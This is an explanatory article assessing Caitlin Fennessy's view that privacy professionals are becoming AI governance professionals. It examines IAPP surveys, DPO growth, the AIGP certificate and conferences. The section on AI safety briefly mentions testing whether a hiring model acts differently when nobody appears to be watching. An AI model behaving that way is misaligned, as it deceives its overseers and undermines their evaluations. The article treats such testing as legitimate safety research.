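# Caitlin Fennessy's view that privacy professionals are becoming AI governance professionals

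## Who Caitlin Fennessy is and what privacy professionals do

Caitlin Fennessy is vice president and chief knowledge officer of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the largest membership body for privacy professionals. Their job is to see that companies and public bodies handle personal data lawfully and as they have promised. Fennessy argues that AI governance is growing out of this work and, to paraphrase her, that privacy professionals are becoming AI governance professionals. AI governance means the policies, roles and checks by which an organisation decides how to build, buy and use AI.

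Fennessy oversees research, publications and programming at the IAPP, the association that trains and certifies privacy professionals, so she sees a good deal of the profession. She also has a stake in whether privacy professionals are becoming AI governance professionals, because the IAPP now sells training and a certificate in AI governance.

### From trade policy to privacy

Fennessy did not set out to work in privacy. When the IAPP (2021) announced her promotion to her current post, it listed early jobs in the national security division of the White House budget office and with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In 2009 she applied for a trade policy job at the International Trade Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department. In a podcast recorded in February 2023 by Red Clover Advisors, a privacy consultancy, she recalled that Krysten Jenci, the official who hired her,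 said she had one word for her, "privacy". Fennessy replied that she knew nothing about it. Jenci promised that the field would be big and that the IAPP could teach her, and Fennessy started going to IAPP courses and conferences straight away. Privacy was so obscure then that she wrote memos to political leaders explaining why her office should help small businesses move data across the Atlantic instead of helping them build websites.

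Fennessy then spent most of ten years on data transfers. EU law restricts sending personal data to countries with weaker protections. An arrangement called Safe Harbor let US companies receive the data anyway, until the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2015. Fennessy led the career staff, as distinct from the political appointees, in negotiating its replacement, Privacy Shield, and became the program's first director. Privacy Shield allowed US companies to receive personal data from the EU if they publicly committed to a set of privacy rules and certified to the Commerce Department that they followed them. By July 2020, 5,378 companies had signed up, according to the National Law Review.

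That same month the court struck down Privacy Shield too. Fennessy explained the court's two grounds to IAPP readers in *The 'Schrems II' decision*: US surveillance programmes went further than strictly necessary, and Europeans had no effective way to challenge them in court. Companies had no control over these problems, and neither ground concerned whether they had kept the commitments that Privacy Shield relied on.

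By then Fennessy had moved to the IAPP, which hired her in 2019 as a senior privacy fellow. She became its research director before taking her present post in October 2021. She entered the privacy field much as she later describes people entering AI governance. An office needs someone to do unfamiliar work, gives it to a capable person who has never done it, and relies on the IAPP for training. One career can show that such a switch is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

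### What privacy professionals do

Much of a privacy professional's work is knowing what personal data an organisation holds and why. At an online retailer, for example, the privacy team keeps a data map, a running record of what personal data the company collects, which systems store it, who can see it and which outside firms receive it. If the marketing department wants to use home addresses collected for deliveries to target advertising, the team also has to check whether the law and the notice customers saw permit the new use.

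The privacy team also vets vendors. Before the retailer hires a payroll firm or a newsletter service, the team asks where the vendor will store data, how it will secure the data and who else will receive it, then negotiates contract terms that bind the vendor to its answers. The team also handles requests from customers who want their data deleted. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, the company normally has a month to respond. Staff confirm who is asking, find the copies, pass the request on to vendors and keep whatever another law requires the company to retain, such as tax records. European regulators made the right to have data deleted, known as the right to erasure, the subject of their joint enforcement action for 2025, according to Mondaq's *Right to erasure in the spotlight* (2025).

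The most formal task is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a documented review of what a project could do to the people whose data it uses. The GDPR demands one whenever a use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. In practice the steps run roughly as follows:

1. Decide whether the project needs a DPIA. Large-scale use of health records does, for instance, and so do automated decisions with serious effects on people.
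2. Describe the data, where it will go and what the project is for.
3. Ask whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, or whether the project could reach its aim with less data.
4. Work out what could go wrong for the people concerned, how likely it is and how badly it would hurt them.
5. Choose measures to reduce those risks, and record who will carry them out.
6. Take the advice of the organisation's data protection officer, if it has one, and where appropriate the views of the people affected.
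7. Consult the regulator before starting if the risk is still high, and return to the assessment when the project changes.

Privacy staff may have had less practice at this than the legal duty implies. In *Measuring Privacy Operations 2018*, a survey of nearly 500 participants, more respondents conducted DPIAs than any other kind of risk assessment. Yet most of those subject to the GDPR had produced fewer than five since the law took effect, and some had produced none. They answered in the law's first months, so the same teams probably do more DPIAs now.

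Staff also have to keep up with the law. Fennessy said in the podcast that companies mostly ask the IAPP for help with this, often for simple charts comparing the rules of different countries or US states. She said the field developed among lawyers, moved into compliance management as companies built privacy programmes, and has recently become more technical.

### How the GDPR enlarged the profession

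The GDPR added to the workload and obliged many organisations to appoint a data protection officer (DPO). The duty applies to public authorities (except courts) and to organisations whose core business involves either regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale or large-scale handling of sensitive data, such as health or criminal records. The DPO advises on the law, monitors whether the organisation obeys it and deals with the regulator. The organisation must supply the resources for the job and may not tell the DPO how to do it.

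Before the law took effect, an IAPP study estimated that Europe would need at least 28,000 DPOs, and a later one raised the forecast to at least 75,000 worldwide. Fennessy (2019), who had recently joined the IAPP, collected registration figures from regulators in 12 countries, which totalled at least 376,306, and extrapolated to the rest of the European Economic Area from the number of businesses in each country. She estimated that 500,000 organisations had registered a DPO within about a year, far more than either study had forecast. By 2023 the figure had passed 700,000. The *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings Europe's privacy regulators together, repeats that number but cites the IAPP as its source.

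These totals can't be compared directly with the forecasts, which counted officers rather than organisations, because one outside DPO can serve many clients. Fennessy found that almost 52,000 organisations in France shared just under 18,000 DPOs. If that ratio held everywhere, which nobody has shown, 500,000 organisations would have about 170,000 officers, still more than double the forecast. Germany, which required DPOs before the GDPR, accounts for close to 200,000 of the 500,000 organisations, so perhaps 300,000 registrations came from countries where the duty was mostly new. A registration also doesn't always mean a new job, since an employer can give the title to an existing employee.

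The IAPP's membership is a cleaner measure of growth, although it covers only people who chose to join. The association, a not-for-profit founded in 2000 that calls itself policy neutral, had about 30,000 members in 2017. The IAPP (2018) reported more than 44,000 a year later, a rise of 47%, with nearly 13,000 of them in Europe. A more recent version of the IAPP's *Mission and background* put the total at over 90,000, roughly triple the figure from the year before the GDPR took effect. Not all of this growth is in privacy, because the association's mission now includes AI governance and what it calls digital responsibility.

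This rapid growth left gaps. In 2023, 25 European regulators examined the position of DPOs and recorded problems that included too few resources, too little expert knowledge and training, and conflicts of interest. The EDPB recommended that employers give DPOs time to learn about new legislation, including AI laws relevant to their work. European regulators already expected some DPOs to deal with AI, and they were worried about how much work DPOs had.

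### AI governance, AI safety and compliance

People in this debate often use three terms as if they were interchangeable. Suppose the retailer wants to buy software that ranks job applicants.

AI governance is how the company decides whether to buy an AI system, what conditions to set, who is responsible for the results and when to review the system. In *AI governance has officially been woven into the IAPP Global Summit* (2026), Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, reports on a conference panel about the events that should prompt a new review: a new source of data, a drop in the model's performance or a change in the law. AI governance in this sense happens inside organisations and is separate from how states govern AI.

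Compliance means meeting the requirements of laws, standards and internal policies, and being able to prove it. The EU's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk because hiring is on its list of sensitive uses that carry extra legal duties. To comply, the retailer has to find out which of those duties apply to it as a user of the software, carry them out and keep the records. The EDPB expresses a similar attitude when it says that employers assessing what resources a DPO needs should be "ready to show their work".

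AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and much of it is technical research on whether models behave as their developers intend. A safety researcher might test whether the model underneath the hiring software acts differently when it appears that nobody is watching. The retailer almost certainly could not run that test, and its privacy team would not know how to. The field also deals with catastrophic risk, the possibility that very capable AI causes harm across a whole society. In *A view from DC* in December 2026, IAPP writer Zweifel-Keegan described a shift in safety proposals from regulating the model to regulating how fast companies develop it, which is very different from reviewing a vendor.

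The three overlap in practice. A company can make safety tests a condition of purchase, and a law can require a governance process. But a person trained in one has not necessarily learned the others.

### Three readings of the claim

Fennessy claims that AI governance inside organisations is growing out of privacy practice because organisations turned to their privacy staff to set it up. She said in the podcast that it does not much matter whether AI governance is really a privacy issue, since "privacy professionals are being asked to do the work".

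Read as a description, the claim is that privacy staff are already doing AI governance, which surveys can check. *IAPP GPS 2026 reflections* (incbetter, 2026), a newsletter post by an IAPP board member, offers some support. It reports that many privacy teams have taken on AI governance, though some privacy professionals are happy to leave it to others. The post also suggests a motive, which is that privacy teams seem to be losing status and budget. If that is right, some teams want the work because they need it, and an employer can't judge from their interest whether they are good at it.

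Privacy work overlaps with AI governance, but whether privacy staff are well suited to AI governance is unsettled. Ketch's *IAPP Global Privacy Summit Buzz with Myna Partners* makes the usual case that data mapping, purpose limits, vendor oversight and impact assessments all carry over to AI. Ketch is a vendor in the privacy market, so it has a reason to overstate the fit, but the overlap is real. The IAPP's chart *The Intersection of Privacy and AI Governance* (2024) lists impact assessments, risk management and incident response under both fields, and intellectual property, knowledge of machine learning and control over computing power under AI governance alone. Settling the question would require comparing how well AI governance works where privacy staff run it with how well it works where engineers or risk managers do. An employer's choice of the privacy team is weak evidence, because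 that may just have been the most convenient team with an existing process.

In the podcast, Fennessy asserts that privacy staff are already doing AI governance work, and says one reason employers chose them is that the two fields share principles. She says the IAPP's job is to help its members with the work they have been given. She does not make the stronger claim that privacy staff should lead AI governance. Whether they should depends partly on who else is available, and also on whether they are data protection officers (DPOs). EU law bars DPOs, but not other privacy staff, from tasks that create a conflict of interest, and the Court of Justice has held that these include deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. A DPO who chose the retailer's hiring software and set the terms of its use would then have to monitor their own decision. The EDPB wants its guidance on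 conflicts developed further, partly because some DPOs have taken on new roles under the EU's recent digital laws.

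## Her case that AI governance grows out of privacy work

Fennessy made her argument about AI on the Red Clover Advisors podcast in February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT came out. The hosts asked her what risks AI posed for privacy and what part the IAPP should play in educating people about them. She talked mostly about who inside organisations was governing AI.

Fennessy argued that organisations that wanted rules for AI had no AI governance teams, so they turned to their existing privacy staff. The choice came naturally, she said, because familiar privacy principles underpin the AI principles that were becoming common. She added that privacy staff could extend the reviews they already ran. Some were building on their data protection impact assessments to create algorithmic impact assessments, which cover matters such as bias as well as privacy.

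She drew her evidence from the *Privacy and AI Governance Report*, which the IAPP and the consultancy FTI had published that January, based on interviews with AI governance leaders in several sectors. It found that more than half of the organisations developing an approach to AI governance were building it on a mature privacy programme. Legal and privacy staff had played a major part in 80% of the cases where organisations had published guidelines for responsible AI, and 40% of the leaders were building their algorithmic assessments on privacy assessments.

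She also conceded that AI governance needs more than the principles privacy staff know, and that some of those principles, such as transparency, mean something different for AI. A privacy notice can tell a job applicant that a company will use her CV to assess her, but explaining an AI ranking means saying why the model put her fortieth, which the company that built the model may not know. Fennessy added that AI demands much more attention to bias and to where the huge training datasets come from, and said "we're all trying to work this out".

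### Whether the label matters

In Fennessy's view, it doesn't much matter whether AI governance is really a privacy issue. That is hard to fault as a view of what a professional association should do for its members, because a privacy manager who has to review a chatbot by Friday needs help even if another department should have had the job.

Fennessy's reply supports the claim that privacy professionals are becoming AI governance professionals, but only as a description of what is happening. It is a poor reason for an employer to choose the privacy team, since by her own account employers turned to privacy staff partly because they had no one else.

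The label can also affect which AI systems a company reviews. The IAPP's chart comparing the two fields lists "personal data only" under privacy. Suppose a retailer installs AI to steer robots around a warehouse, using no data about people. The privacy team's usual intake process wouldn't flag the system, and no DPIA would be due, but a robot could injure someone. A company that treats AI governance as a branch of privacy has to remember to look for such systems.

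The first step in her argument has also become dated. CMS, an international law firm, cites research by the IAPP and the accountancy firm EY in which 60% of organisations had a dedicated AI governance function or planned one within a year. Privacy staff may well fill those new posts, but employers can now choose whom to appoint, which they could not do in Fennessy's account.

Fennessy does not appear to have publicly revised or restated the argument since then. The IAPP's position has moved somewhat. Its *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report* acknowledges a need to professionalise AI governance "as its own domain", while its *Digital governance in 2026* says the old divisions between privacy, security, AI and ethics have effectively collapsed. Fennessy made neither statement, and they don't establish whether she still thinks the label is unimportant.

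### What the surveys count

The interviews in the FTI report are the most direct evidence for Fennessy's account, because the researchers spoke to people who were building AI governance. But she didn't say in the podcast how many interviews there were, and "more than half" means a large minority may have built on something else. The 80% figure combines legal and privacy staff, so it can't show how much of the drafting privacy staff did. The IAPP later described the 40% differently, as organisations using existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk. A company that only ran its ordinary DPIA on an AI product could fit that description.

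The IAPP later surveyed its members, in April and May 2024, for its *Privacy Governance Report 2024*, and more than 670 people in 45 countries replied. About 80% said their privacy function had acquired extra duties, and 68% *of that group* had acquired AI governance. That is about 54% of all respondents, which fits the report's other finding that 55% worked in functions with AI governance duties. The 68% is often repeated as the share of all privacy professionals who have taken on AI governance. Troester-Falk's *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk*, a July 2026 opinion piece on the IAPP's site, credits that figure to the association's latest salary survey instead of the 2024 report.

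Even 54% overstates how many individuals do the work, since the question was about the privacy function and would count a privacy analyst whose manager handles AI. The IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025) covered people's own jobs, based on more than 1,600 replies from over 60 countries in March and April 2025. According to Captain Compliance's *IAPP Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, a summary by a privacy software vendor, 36% of respondents had AI responsibilities, and 98% of those also worked in privacy. The 98% supports Fennessy's view less than it seems to, because it mostly reflects who answered the survey, and at least 77% of respondents held an IAPP certificate.

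The salary survey does suggest a motive for privacy professionals to take on AI governance. Median pay was $169,700 for people working in both fields, against $123,000 for those in privacy alone. Some of that gap may be seniority, because senior people tend to have broader jobs, but an ambitious privacy manager could easily conclude that adding AI work would raise their pay.

The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, produced with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, found that 77% of organisations were working on AI governance. The 2024 privacy report gave the same figure and announced a separate publication on the survey's AI questions. Both figures almost certainly come from the same survey answers, so the later one doesn't confirm the earlier one.

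The 2025 report also found that where privacy had primary responsibility for AI governance, 67% of respondents were confident that their organisation could comply with the EU AI Act, compared with 52% overall. Much of that confidence presumably came from privacy staff assessing their own department. AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* misreported the 67% as the share of companies that give the privacy function primary responsibility for AI governance.

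The IAPP's 2026 survey has so far added little about who does AI governance work. LaLonde (2026), in *Navigate*, charts the digital risks that nearly 600 respondents considered most important, each choosing three from a list of 22. The chart shows which risks worry people in these fields, but not which departments handle them.

The IAPP sends all its governance surveys to its own members, so a company where engineers run AI governance and nobody works full time on privacy will rarely appear in the results. If a company has both teams, the person answering probably works in privacy and knows more about what privacy has taken on than about what engineering has. Only about one member in a hundred replies, and members with AI duties may be more willing to answer. Several respondents may work for the same large employer, so "77% of organisations" means 77% of respondents. Casovan told AdExchanger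 that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias", which understates the bias on the question of who leads AI governance.

The surveys are enough to support Fennessy's descriptive claim, which requires only that many privacy staff work on AI. They can't show how often privacy teams lead this work across the economy. That would require taking a random sample of organisations, including those without a privacy team, and asking each one who is responsible for AI governance.

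### Privacy as one department among several

The IAPP's own numbers fit a different account, in which privacy is one of several departments that have taken on AI work. When the IAPP asked which functions had or would have additional responsibility for AI governance, 57% of respondents named privacy, 55% legal, 53% security and 52% IT. Data governance, executive leadership, ethics, product development, audit and vendor management followed. Respondents named about four functions each on average. Privacy's two-point lead over legal is not meaningful, since the survey was of a privacy association's members.

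People from the other departments also claim a role in AI governance. Great Gu, a security chief at the consumer health company Haleon, argues in *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance* (September 2026) that security leaders must help turn privacy principles into controls that a company can enforce. Jenny Le, a director at EY, told an IAPP conference that companies need both a good lawyer and a good IT specialist (CIO Dive, 2025). Nina Bryant and Meredith Brown of FTI, the firm behind the report Fennessy relied on, wrote on the IAPP's site that ownership "often sits across multiple business areas", but they still saw an opening for privacy officers wherever responsibility was unclear. They reasoned partly that companies already feel swamped by risk reviews and would rather add AI questions to a DPIA than create another process. That is a sensible way to save effort, but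 it is little evidence that the extended DPIA is any good.

CMS cites the overlap in skills and processes, and privacy staff's habit of working across departments, as reasons to combine the roles. But it warns that these staff already have a heavy workload, may not understand the technology and could face conflicts of interest. It concludes that they can play a valuable part if employers train them and define the roles clearly.

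The workload objection has grown stronger since Fennessy spoke. In the podcast she said that privacy teams had grown by 12% in the IAPP's latest governance survey. ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its 2026 report and found a median team of five, down from eight a year earlier. The two associations reach different people, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a team of five can't absorb a new field as easily as a growing team can. The knowledge gap extends beyond privacy staff. Half the respondents to the IAPP's 2024 survey said poor understanding of AI or of the rules for it hampered their organisation's work.

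The conflict of interest that CMS has in mind concerns data. Privacy law requires companies to collect and keep only the personal data they need, a rule called data minimisation, but an AI system may become more reliable with more data. The IAPP's chart lists a related conflict between minimisation and "data democratization", or giving more people in an organisation access to its data. In the IAPP's 2024 survey, 21% of respondents said that the desire to use AI was making minimisation a lower priority at their organisation. Someone responsible for both privacy and AI has to decide which aim takes priority, and colleagues may never hear the case for the other.

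On the IAPP's site, Azelya Tanriverdi, director of data privacy at Fitch Ratings, makes a strong case for privacy staff. She says she has never written code and was frightened when she first had to review AI. She found that most of the work was settling who was accountable, why a system existed and how it might harm people. Privacy staff had been asking such questions about unfamiliar software for years. She accepts that someone has to check a model's fairness, but says privacy professionals don't have to do it themselves and can make sure that an accountable person does.

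Teresa Troester-Falk, who founded the consultancy BlueSky PrivacyStack, goes further in dividing up the work. Troester-Falk sorts it into four categories:

- **Keep** what privacy staff already do, such as checking whether a new use of data fits the original purpose.
- **Learn** enough about AI to ask questions that a standard privacy form misses.
- **Redirect** technical work to the people who can do it. Attacking a model to find its weaknesses belongs with security, for example.
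- **Buy** tools or outside help that the organisation can't supply itself.

She also traces Fennessy's second step, the shared principles, further back. She writes that privacy groups were developing accountability frameworks more than 15 years ago, and that in 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission was examining whether algorithms harmed some groups more than others. But she describes the commission's analysis as resting on civil rights law, so AI governance also has roots outside privacy.

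Tanriverdi and Troester-Falk both want privacy staff involved, but not testing models. Gu wants security to enforce privacy principles, not replace them. Much of the dispute over who should own AI governance is therefore about who coordinates the work and who can stop a project. Practice also varies. In the IAPP's figures, 23% of AI governance departments report to the general counsel or head of legal, the most common arrangement. Another 17% report to the chief executive and 14% to the chief information officer, and 39% of organisations have an AI governance committee. Casovan told AdExchanger that no consistent model exists yet. In some organisations, she said, privacy staff have added AI to their existing work. In others, the privacy professional has literally become an AI governance professional, working almost entirely on AI governance while somebody else has taken over privacy.

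### A tool that screens job applications

The division of labour is easier to judge for a single purchase, such as the retailer's software for ranking job applicants. Justin Daniels, one of the podcast's hosts, brought up tools like this with Fennessy. He worried that hackers could work out whose CVs supposedly anonymous data came from. She answered that privacy and security depend on each other. They didn't discuss whether such a tool ranks people fairly.

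The retailer's ordinary DPIA would catch quite a lot, all of which falls under "keep". Staff would ask what the software collects, who receives it, how long the vendor keeps it, what applicants are told and whether a person looks at the rejections. They might discover that the form demands a date of birth the ranking doesn't need, or that the contract lets the vendor train its product on applicants' data. Because a DPIA covers harm to people, they should also record unfair rejection as a risk.

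Deletion is harder if the vendor has already trained the ranking model on the data. Suppose a rejected applicant asks the retailer to erase her data. The privacy team can delete her CV and tell the vendor to do the same, but this doesn't change the model. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical settings across many examples, and no single setting holds her record. The vendor could retrain the model without her CV, which may be expensive, or try "unlearning", a set of techniques for reducing the influence of particular data on a finished model. Many vendors have put neither into practice at scale, according to Troester-Falk, so they may be unable to do what familiar deletion language in a contract requires. She wants privacy staff to ask what deletion means for this system and how the vendor can demonstrate it. The best time to ask is before signing, when the retailer can still insist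 that the vendor keep its applicants' data out of training.

Anyone in the privacy team could also do a sum to check the software for bias. If 600 men and 400 women apply and the software shortlists 120 of the men and 48 of the women, it has picked 20% of the men and 12% of the women, so women get through at 0.6 times the rate of men. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning of discrimination.

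Interpreting the result takes a statistician or data scientist. The gap could reflect chance, especially in smaller groups, or a difference in relevant experience. Removing the applicant's sex from the data may not help, because a career break or membership of a women's sports club can reveal it. The tester also has to choose a measure of fairness. One measure compares the shares of men and women shortlisted, and another compares the shares of qualified men and women shortlisted. If a larger share of one group is qualified, a tool that is equally accurate for both will usually shortlist them at different rates.

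The test brings back the conflict over minimisation. The tester needs to know each person's sex to compare men with women, and needs data on race to check for racial bias, but a privacy team would normally advise the retailer not to collect data on race. The privacy team can do more than approve the test. It can limit who sees the data, keep it away from recruiters and set a date for deleting it.

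Troester-Falk would have the privacy team help write the requirement to test the tool before use and monitor it afterwards, while data scientists would choose the methods and run the tests. She admits that many organisations have no team ready to do this work, and that the privacy team then tends to take it on by default. If the retailer employs no data scientists, it will have to pay an independent auditor. Its privacy staff will still need to know enough to notice if the vendor's fairness report covers only men and women, or is based on tests with applicants for a different kind of job.

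## The IAPP's centre, certificate and conferences

Three months after Fennessy's podcast, the IAPP began to offer the help she had said its members needed. On 10 May 2023 it launched the AI Governance Center, a unit within the association that provides training, certification, news and events. In a letter to members, the IAPP said that its board had approved the centre unanimously and that many members were "already doing the work". In the public announcement (IAPP, 2023), J. Trevor Hughes, the association's president and chief executive, called privacy professionals "well suited" to handling AI's risks.

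Hughes was more guarded in interviews. In Tech Brew's *Big Tech execs to advise on ‘upskilling’ for AI governance*, he said privacy professionals had "massively transferable skills" but still needed to learn about algorithmic bias, testing for discrimination, content moderation and intellectual property. He argued in InformationWeek's *Can Privacy Professionals Bring Governance to AI Before Regulators?* that many think tanks and universities were studying AI, but nobody was training the people who would do the work inside organisations.

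In June 2023 the IAPP published a body of knowledge, which listed what its planned certificate would cover. Doug Forman, the certification director, told the IAPP's news service that so many people volunteered that his team finished "much more quickly than we normally would". Online training followed on 2 October. The IAPP's *45 Global Organizations Commit to Training AI Governance Professionals* (2023), published the same day, named 45 supporters that had promised to train more than 1,000 employees in total, or about 22 each on average.

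On 12 October the IAPP (2023) appointed Ashley Casovan as the centre's first managing director. She had led the Canadian government's work on a responsible AI policy and then run the non-profit Responsible AI Institute, so she came to AI governance from data policy rather than privacy, the path Fennessy describes. The centre held its first conference in Boston that November. On 5 March 2024 the IAPP (2024) announced the examination for its new certificate, Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP), which the first candidates were due to sit on 4 April.

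The centre's advisory board, which helped to write the body of knowledge, leaned heavily towards privacy. Five of the original 17 members were chief privacy officers, at Fanatics, Microsoft, Google, IBM and eBay, and three more had privacy in their job title or their firm's name. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, was the only member who was clearly a technical researcher, although Dennis Hirsch, a law professor at Ohio State, also held a computer science title.

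By late 2026 the board had 18 members, eight of them from the original group, according to the IAPP's *AI governance* page. Only two ran a company's privacy function. The newcomers included lawyers from the AI developers OpenAI and Cohere, the founder of Credo AI, and Rumman Chowdhury, who heads Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Chowdhury was one of two technical members, so the privacy officers' replacements were mostly other lawyers and executives.

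### What the AIGP examination tests

According to the IAPP's candidate handbook (2024), the AIGP examination has no prerequisites, and candidates can take it at a test centre or at home under remote supervision. They get two and three-quarter hours, plus an optional break, to answer 100 multiple-choice questions. About 30% of the questions relate to case studies, and only 85 count towards the result. The IAPP converts the marks to a scale from 100 to 500, and the pass mark is 300.

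The IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of preparation and includes sample questions. One is about what makes an AI system explainable, and the answer is that people can understand its inputs, outputs and workings. In another, candidates must pick the right three of five things a company might monitor once a model is in use, with no partial credit.

The exam costs $649 for IAPP members and $799 for everyone else, and Open Exam Prep's *200+ Free AIGP Practice Questions* lists the same prices for 2026. The certificate lasts two years. To renew it, holders must earn 20 continuing education credits and either pay $250 or keep up their IAPP membership, which costs $295 a year.

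The current syllabus, version 2.1, took effect on 2 February 2026 and has four domains. The question ranges below come from the previous version, in the IAPP's *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025). The IAPP's exam page, *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional*, lists the changes made for version 2.1, and the ranges are not among them.

| Domain | Scored questions | Main content |
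|---|---|---|
| Foundations of AI governance | 16–20 | What AI is, its risks, who is responsible, company policies |
| Laws, standards and frameworks | 19–23 | Existing laws that apply to AI, AI-specific laws, industry standards |
| Governing AI development | 21–25 | Design, training data, testing, release and monitoring |
| Governing AI deployment and use | 21–25 | Choosing a system, assessing it, vendor terms, monitoring and shutting it down |

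The blueprint splits these domains into 13 competencies, each with its own range of question numbers, and the midpoints add up to 85. When the competencies are sorted by main subject, about 21 questions (25%) concern laws and standards, 36 (42%) concern company process, such as assigning roles, assessing impacts and managing vendors, and 28 (33%) concern how models work, how to test them and why they fail. Roughly two thirds of the examination therefore tests law and process. The remaining third overstates the technical share, because it includes every question on training data and on releasing a model, some of which are about keeping records. Only about 12 questions (14%) come from the competencies on what AI is and how types of model differ.

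About five questions cover existing privacy law. A privacy manager would also recognise much of the process material, but the IAPP calls responsible AI "largely a discrete domain of knowledge" in its handbook, where it explains why AIGP holders need their own continuing education. The syllabus is therefore more consistent with Fennessy's view that privacy staff can extend their existing reviews than with the idea that they already know the subject.

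The syllabus has changed a good deal since 2023. The first examination covered seven domains, which the IAPP condensed to four in February 2025, according to its *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*. The new version separated building an AI system from using one and focused on "practical responsibilities, not theoretical questions". It left out individual US state laws on AI because they were too piecemeal. Version 2.1 made smaller changes. The part that dealt only with the EU AI Act now also covers AI laws passed elsewhere, and the syllabus refers to AI systems as well as models. Forman had expected a review every six months, but the IAPP now reviews the syllabus once a year, which is slow for a field changing this fast.

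The IAPP does not appear to publish the number of AIGP holders. White reports in *Caitlyn Tobey receives the IAPP's 100,000th certification* that the IAPP has issued more than 100,000 certificates, but that total includes its much older privacy certificates. The news site AlgeriaTech says fewer than 4,000 people hold the AIGP. That figure may be unreliable, because Hughes had used a similar one, "over 4,000", for people who had signed up for the *training* by March 2024.

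### What a pass shows

The handbook says the examination is meant to determine "professional competence and experience", but it can't determine experience, since someone with none can pass. The blueprint says most questions test whether candidates can remember, understand, apply or analyse the material, all of which rank below evaluating and creating on the scale it uses. A multiple-choice question can establish that a candidate knows hiring software needs a bias test, but not that the candidate would notice a flaw in a vendor's test report or could persuade a sales director to delay a launch.

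In the FAIR Institute's *Why I Failed the AIGP Exam*, a risk analyst with two IAPP privacy certificates makes the harsher complaint that the exam rewarded "utopian" answers over the decisions a business would really make. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one person who failed, and the FAIR Institute promotes its own method of measuring risk. The answer a business finds practical may also be wrong, especially if it means keeping a biased system running.

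The IAPP can partly defend the certificate's quality. Separate groups of experts write the training and the examination to keep the two impartial, and the association uses statistical analysis to help set the pass mark. Holders can also earn up to seven of their 20 renewal credits through practical work, such as auditing an AI system or red-teaming it (attacking it to find weaknesses). But that work is optional and comes after the certificate.

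The AIGP also lacks accreditation from ANAB, a US body that checks certification programmes, although the IAPP's older certificates have it. Training Camp, which sells exam preparation, attributes this to the programme's age in its guide *IAPP AIGP Certification*. Accreditation would be better evidence of how the IAPP runs the examination than of how well holders do their jobs. Nobody appears to have compared the work of AIGP holders with that of people without the certificate, so an employer should treat a pass as evidence of basic knowledge and ask about practical work separately.

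### From separate conferences to shared ones

The first AI Governance Global conference, in Boston in November 2023, filled all 1,200 places. Marathe (2023), in *In Case You Missed It*, reported that many attendees were lawyers, technologists and policy advisers. One subject was algorithmic disgorgement, in which the US Federal Trade Commission makes a company delete a model built with improperly obtained data. The programme also included a panel on the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, according to the announcement *AI Governance Global Conference 2023, Panel 2/2* (2023).

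The European conference was held in Brussels in 2024 and in Dublin in May 2025, when it drew nearly 700 people, according to Forvis Mazars' *Key takeaways from IAPP AI Governance Global Europe 2025* (2025). The IAPP's calendar listed the North American conference in Boston again in September 2025. The IAPP combined the next one, in Seattle in October 2026, with Privacy. Security. Risk., an existing conference. The European conference was still separate in Dublin in June 2026, but the IAPP will hold it alongside its UK data protection conference in London in April 2027.

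The association's main annual conference also changed. Newman and Swift (2026), in *Global data-protection, AI pros set to converge on DC for IAPP summit*, noted that for the first time "privacy" was not the only subject in its title. Casovan (2026) wrote afterwards, in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, that AI governance "no longer seemed like an addition to a privacy conference". She said that panels with practical examples had replaced introductory talks on the EU AI Act, and that participants asked more specific questions. She attributed much of this to organisations' changing needs.

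Casovan was describing the Global Summit and didn't explain why the IAPP was merging its AI conferences. The merger fits her account of two fields growing together, but the IAPP may also have merged them because one large event is cheaper to run and easier to fill than two. Attendance doesn't help much in deciding between these explanations, since the Boston and Dublin conferences were on different continents and the first had the advantage of being new.

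### The argument for a new profession

The IAPP gave its reasons for all this in an essay, *The time to professionalize AI governance is now*. The essay is in the association's name, so its argument shouldn't be credited to Fennessy. It probably dates from the second half of 2023, because it describes the EU AI Act as a draft and a Canadian code of practice for generative AI as a proposal.

The IAPP argues that rules are "just words" unless trained people put them into practice. It says the GDPR left employers short of privacy staff long after the law took effect. It predicts that employers will soon need "hundreds of thousands" of AI governance professionals and concludes that training them only after AI laws arrive would repeat the mistake made with the GDPR. It wants shared knowledge, recognised certificates, codes of conduct and laws that require qualified staff.

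The essay gives no calculation for "hundreds of thousands". The IAPP's forecasts before the GDPR turned out too low, so a large number isn't absurd. But the EU AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's duty to appoint a data protection officer, which weakens the comparison. The IAPP cites the Act's requirement that competent, trained people oversee high-risk systems. The retailer described earlier could meet it by training a recruiter in how the ranking software works and giving them the authority to overrule it, so it might not need to hire anyone.

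The essay is also less enthusiastic about privacy staff than the launch announcement was. It calls using existing professionals "only a partial solution" and lists privacy alongside cybersecurity, data governance, risk management, compliance and ethics as fields whose staff could retrain. Fennessy explains why AI governance work went to privacy teams in 2023, but the IAPP's case for an AI governance profession implies that the work shouldn't simply stay with them.

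### Who earns money from the demand

The IAPP sells the training and certificates that it says the world urgently needs. US tax law treats it as a business league, a non-profit that serves its trade's interests, according to ProPublica's *International Association Of Privacy Professionals*. Lucido Data's *International Association of Privacy* lists its revenue as $71.3 million in its 2024 filing. Training and certification come first among the activities in its 2023 accounts, according to the summary in Intellispect's *International Association of Privacy Professionals*.

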